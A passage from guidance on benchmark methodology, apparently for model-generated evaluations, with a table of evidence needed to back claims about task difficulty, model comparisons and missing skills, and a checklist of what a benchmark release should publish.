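| This set is harder | Held-out models score lower on it than on a comparison set under the same settings. An audit shows that broken tasks can't explain the drop. | The model used for selection fails it |
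| Model A beats model B | Neither model, nor a close relative, wrote, judged or selected the tasks. A paired test on new attempts favours A, and the result survives a change of generator and judge. | A has a higher total score |
| Models lack this skill | People with the skill complete the tasks, while a range of models fail with several prompts and ample time and tools. The models pass similar tasks that don't need the skill. | Most models score near zero |

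Some builders can't meet the third standard because every leading model helped create the benchmark. They can still report how each model's score changes when they leave out the tasks it wrote and the tasks they selected because it failed them.

### What to publish

Readers can check these claims only if the builder publishes enough detail. A release should include:

- the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, its parts, and the number of tasks for each
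- the names, versions and prompts of every generator, judge and selecting model, and which of them are related
- the selection rule, including how it treats ties and how many attempts each model made
- the number of candidates that entered and left at each stage, with the reasons for rejecting them
- the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates for each task format
- the results of the human audit, with separate figures for the hardest tasks
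- every model's result on every task, stating whether the scores reuse attempts from the selection stage
- scores for held-out models, separate from those of models that helped to build the benchmark
- the scoring program, the limits on time and output, and the share of answers it couldn't read
- the rankings obtained with a different generator, judge and random seed
- a dated record of corrections, with new scores for any models they affect

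If publishing the tasks would let them leak into training data, the builder can keep some private and give independent auditors access to them.
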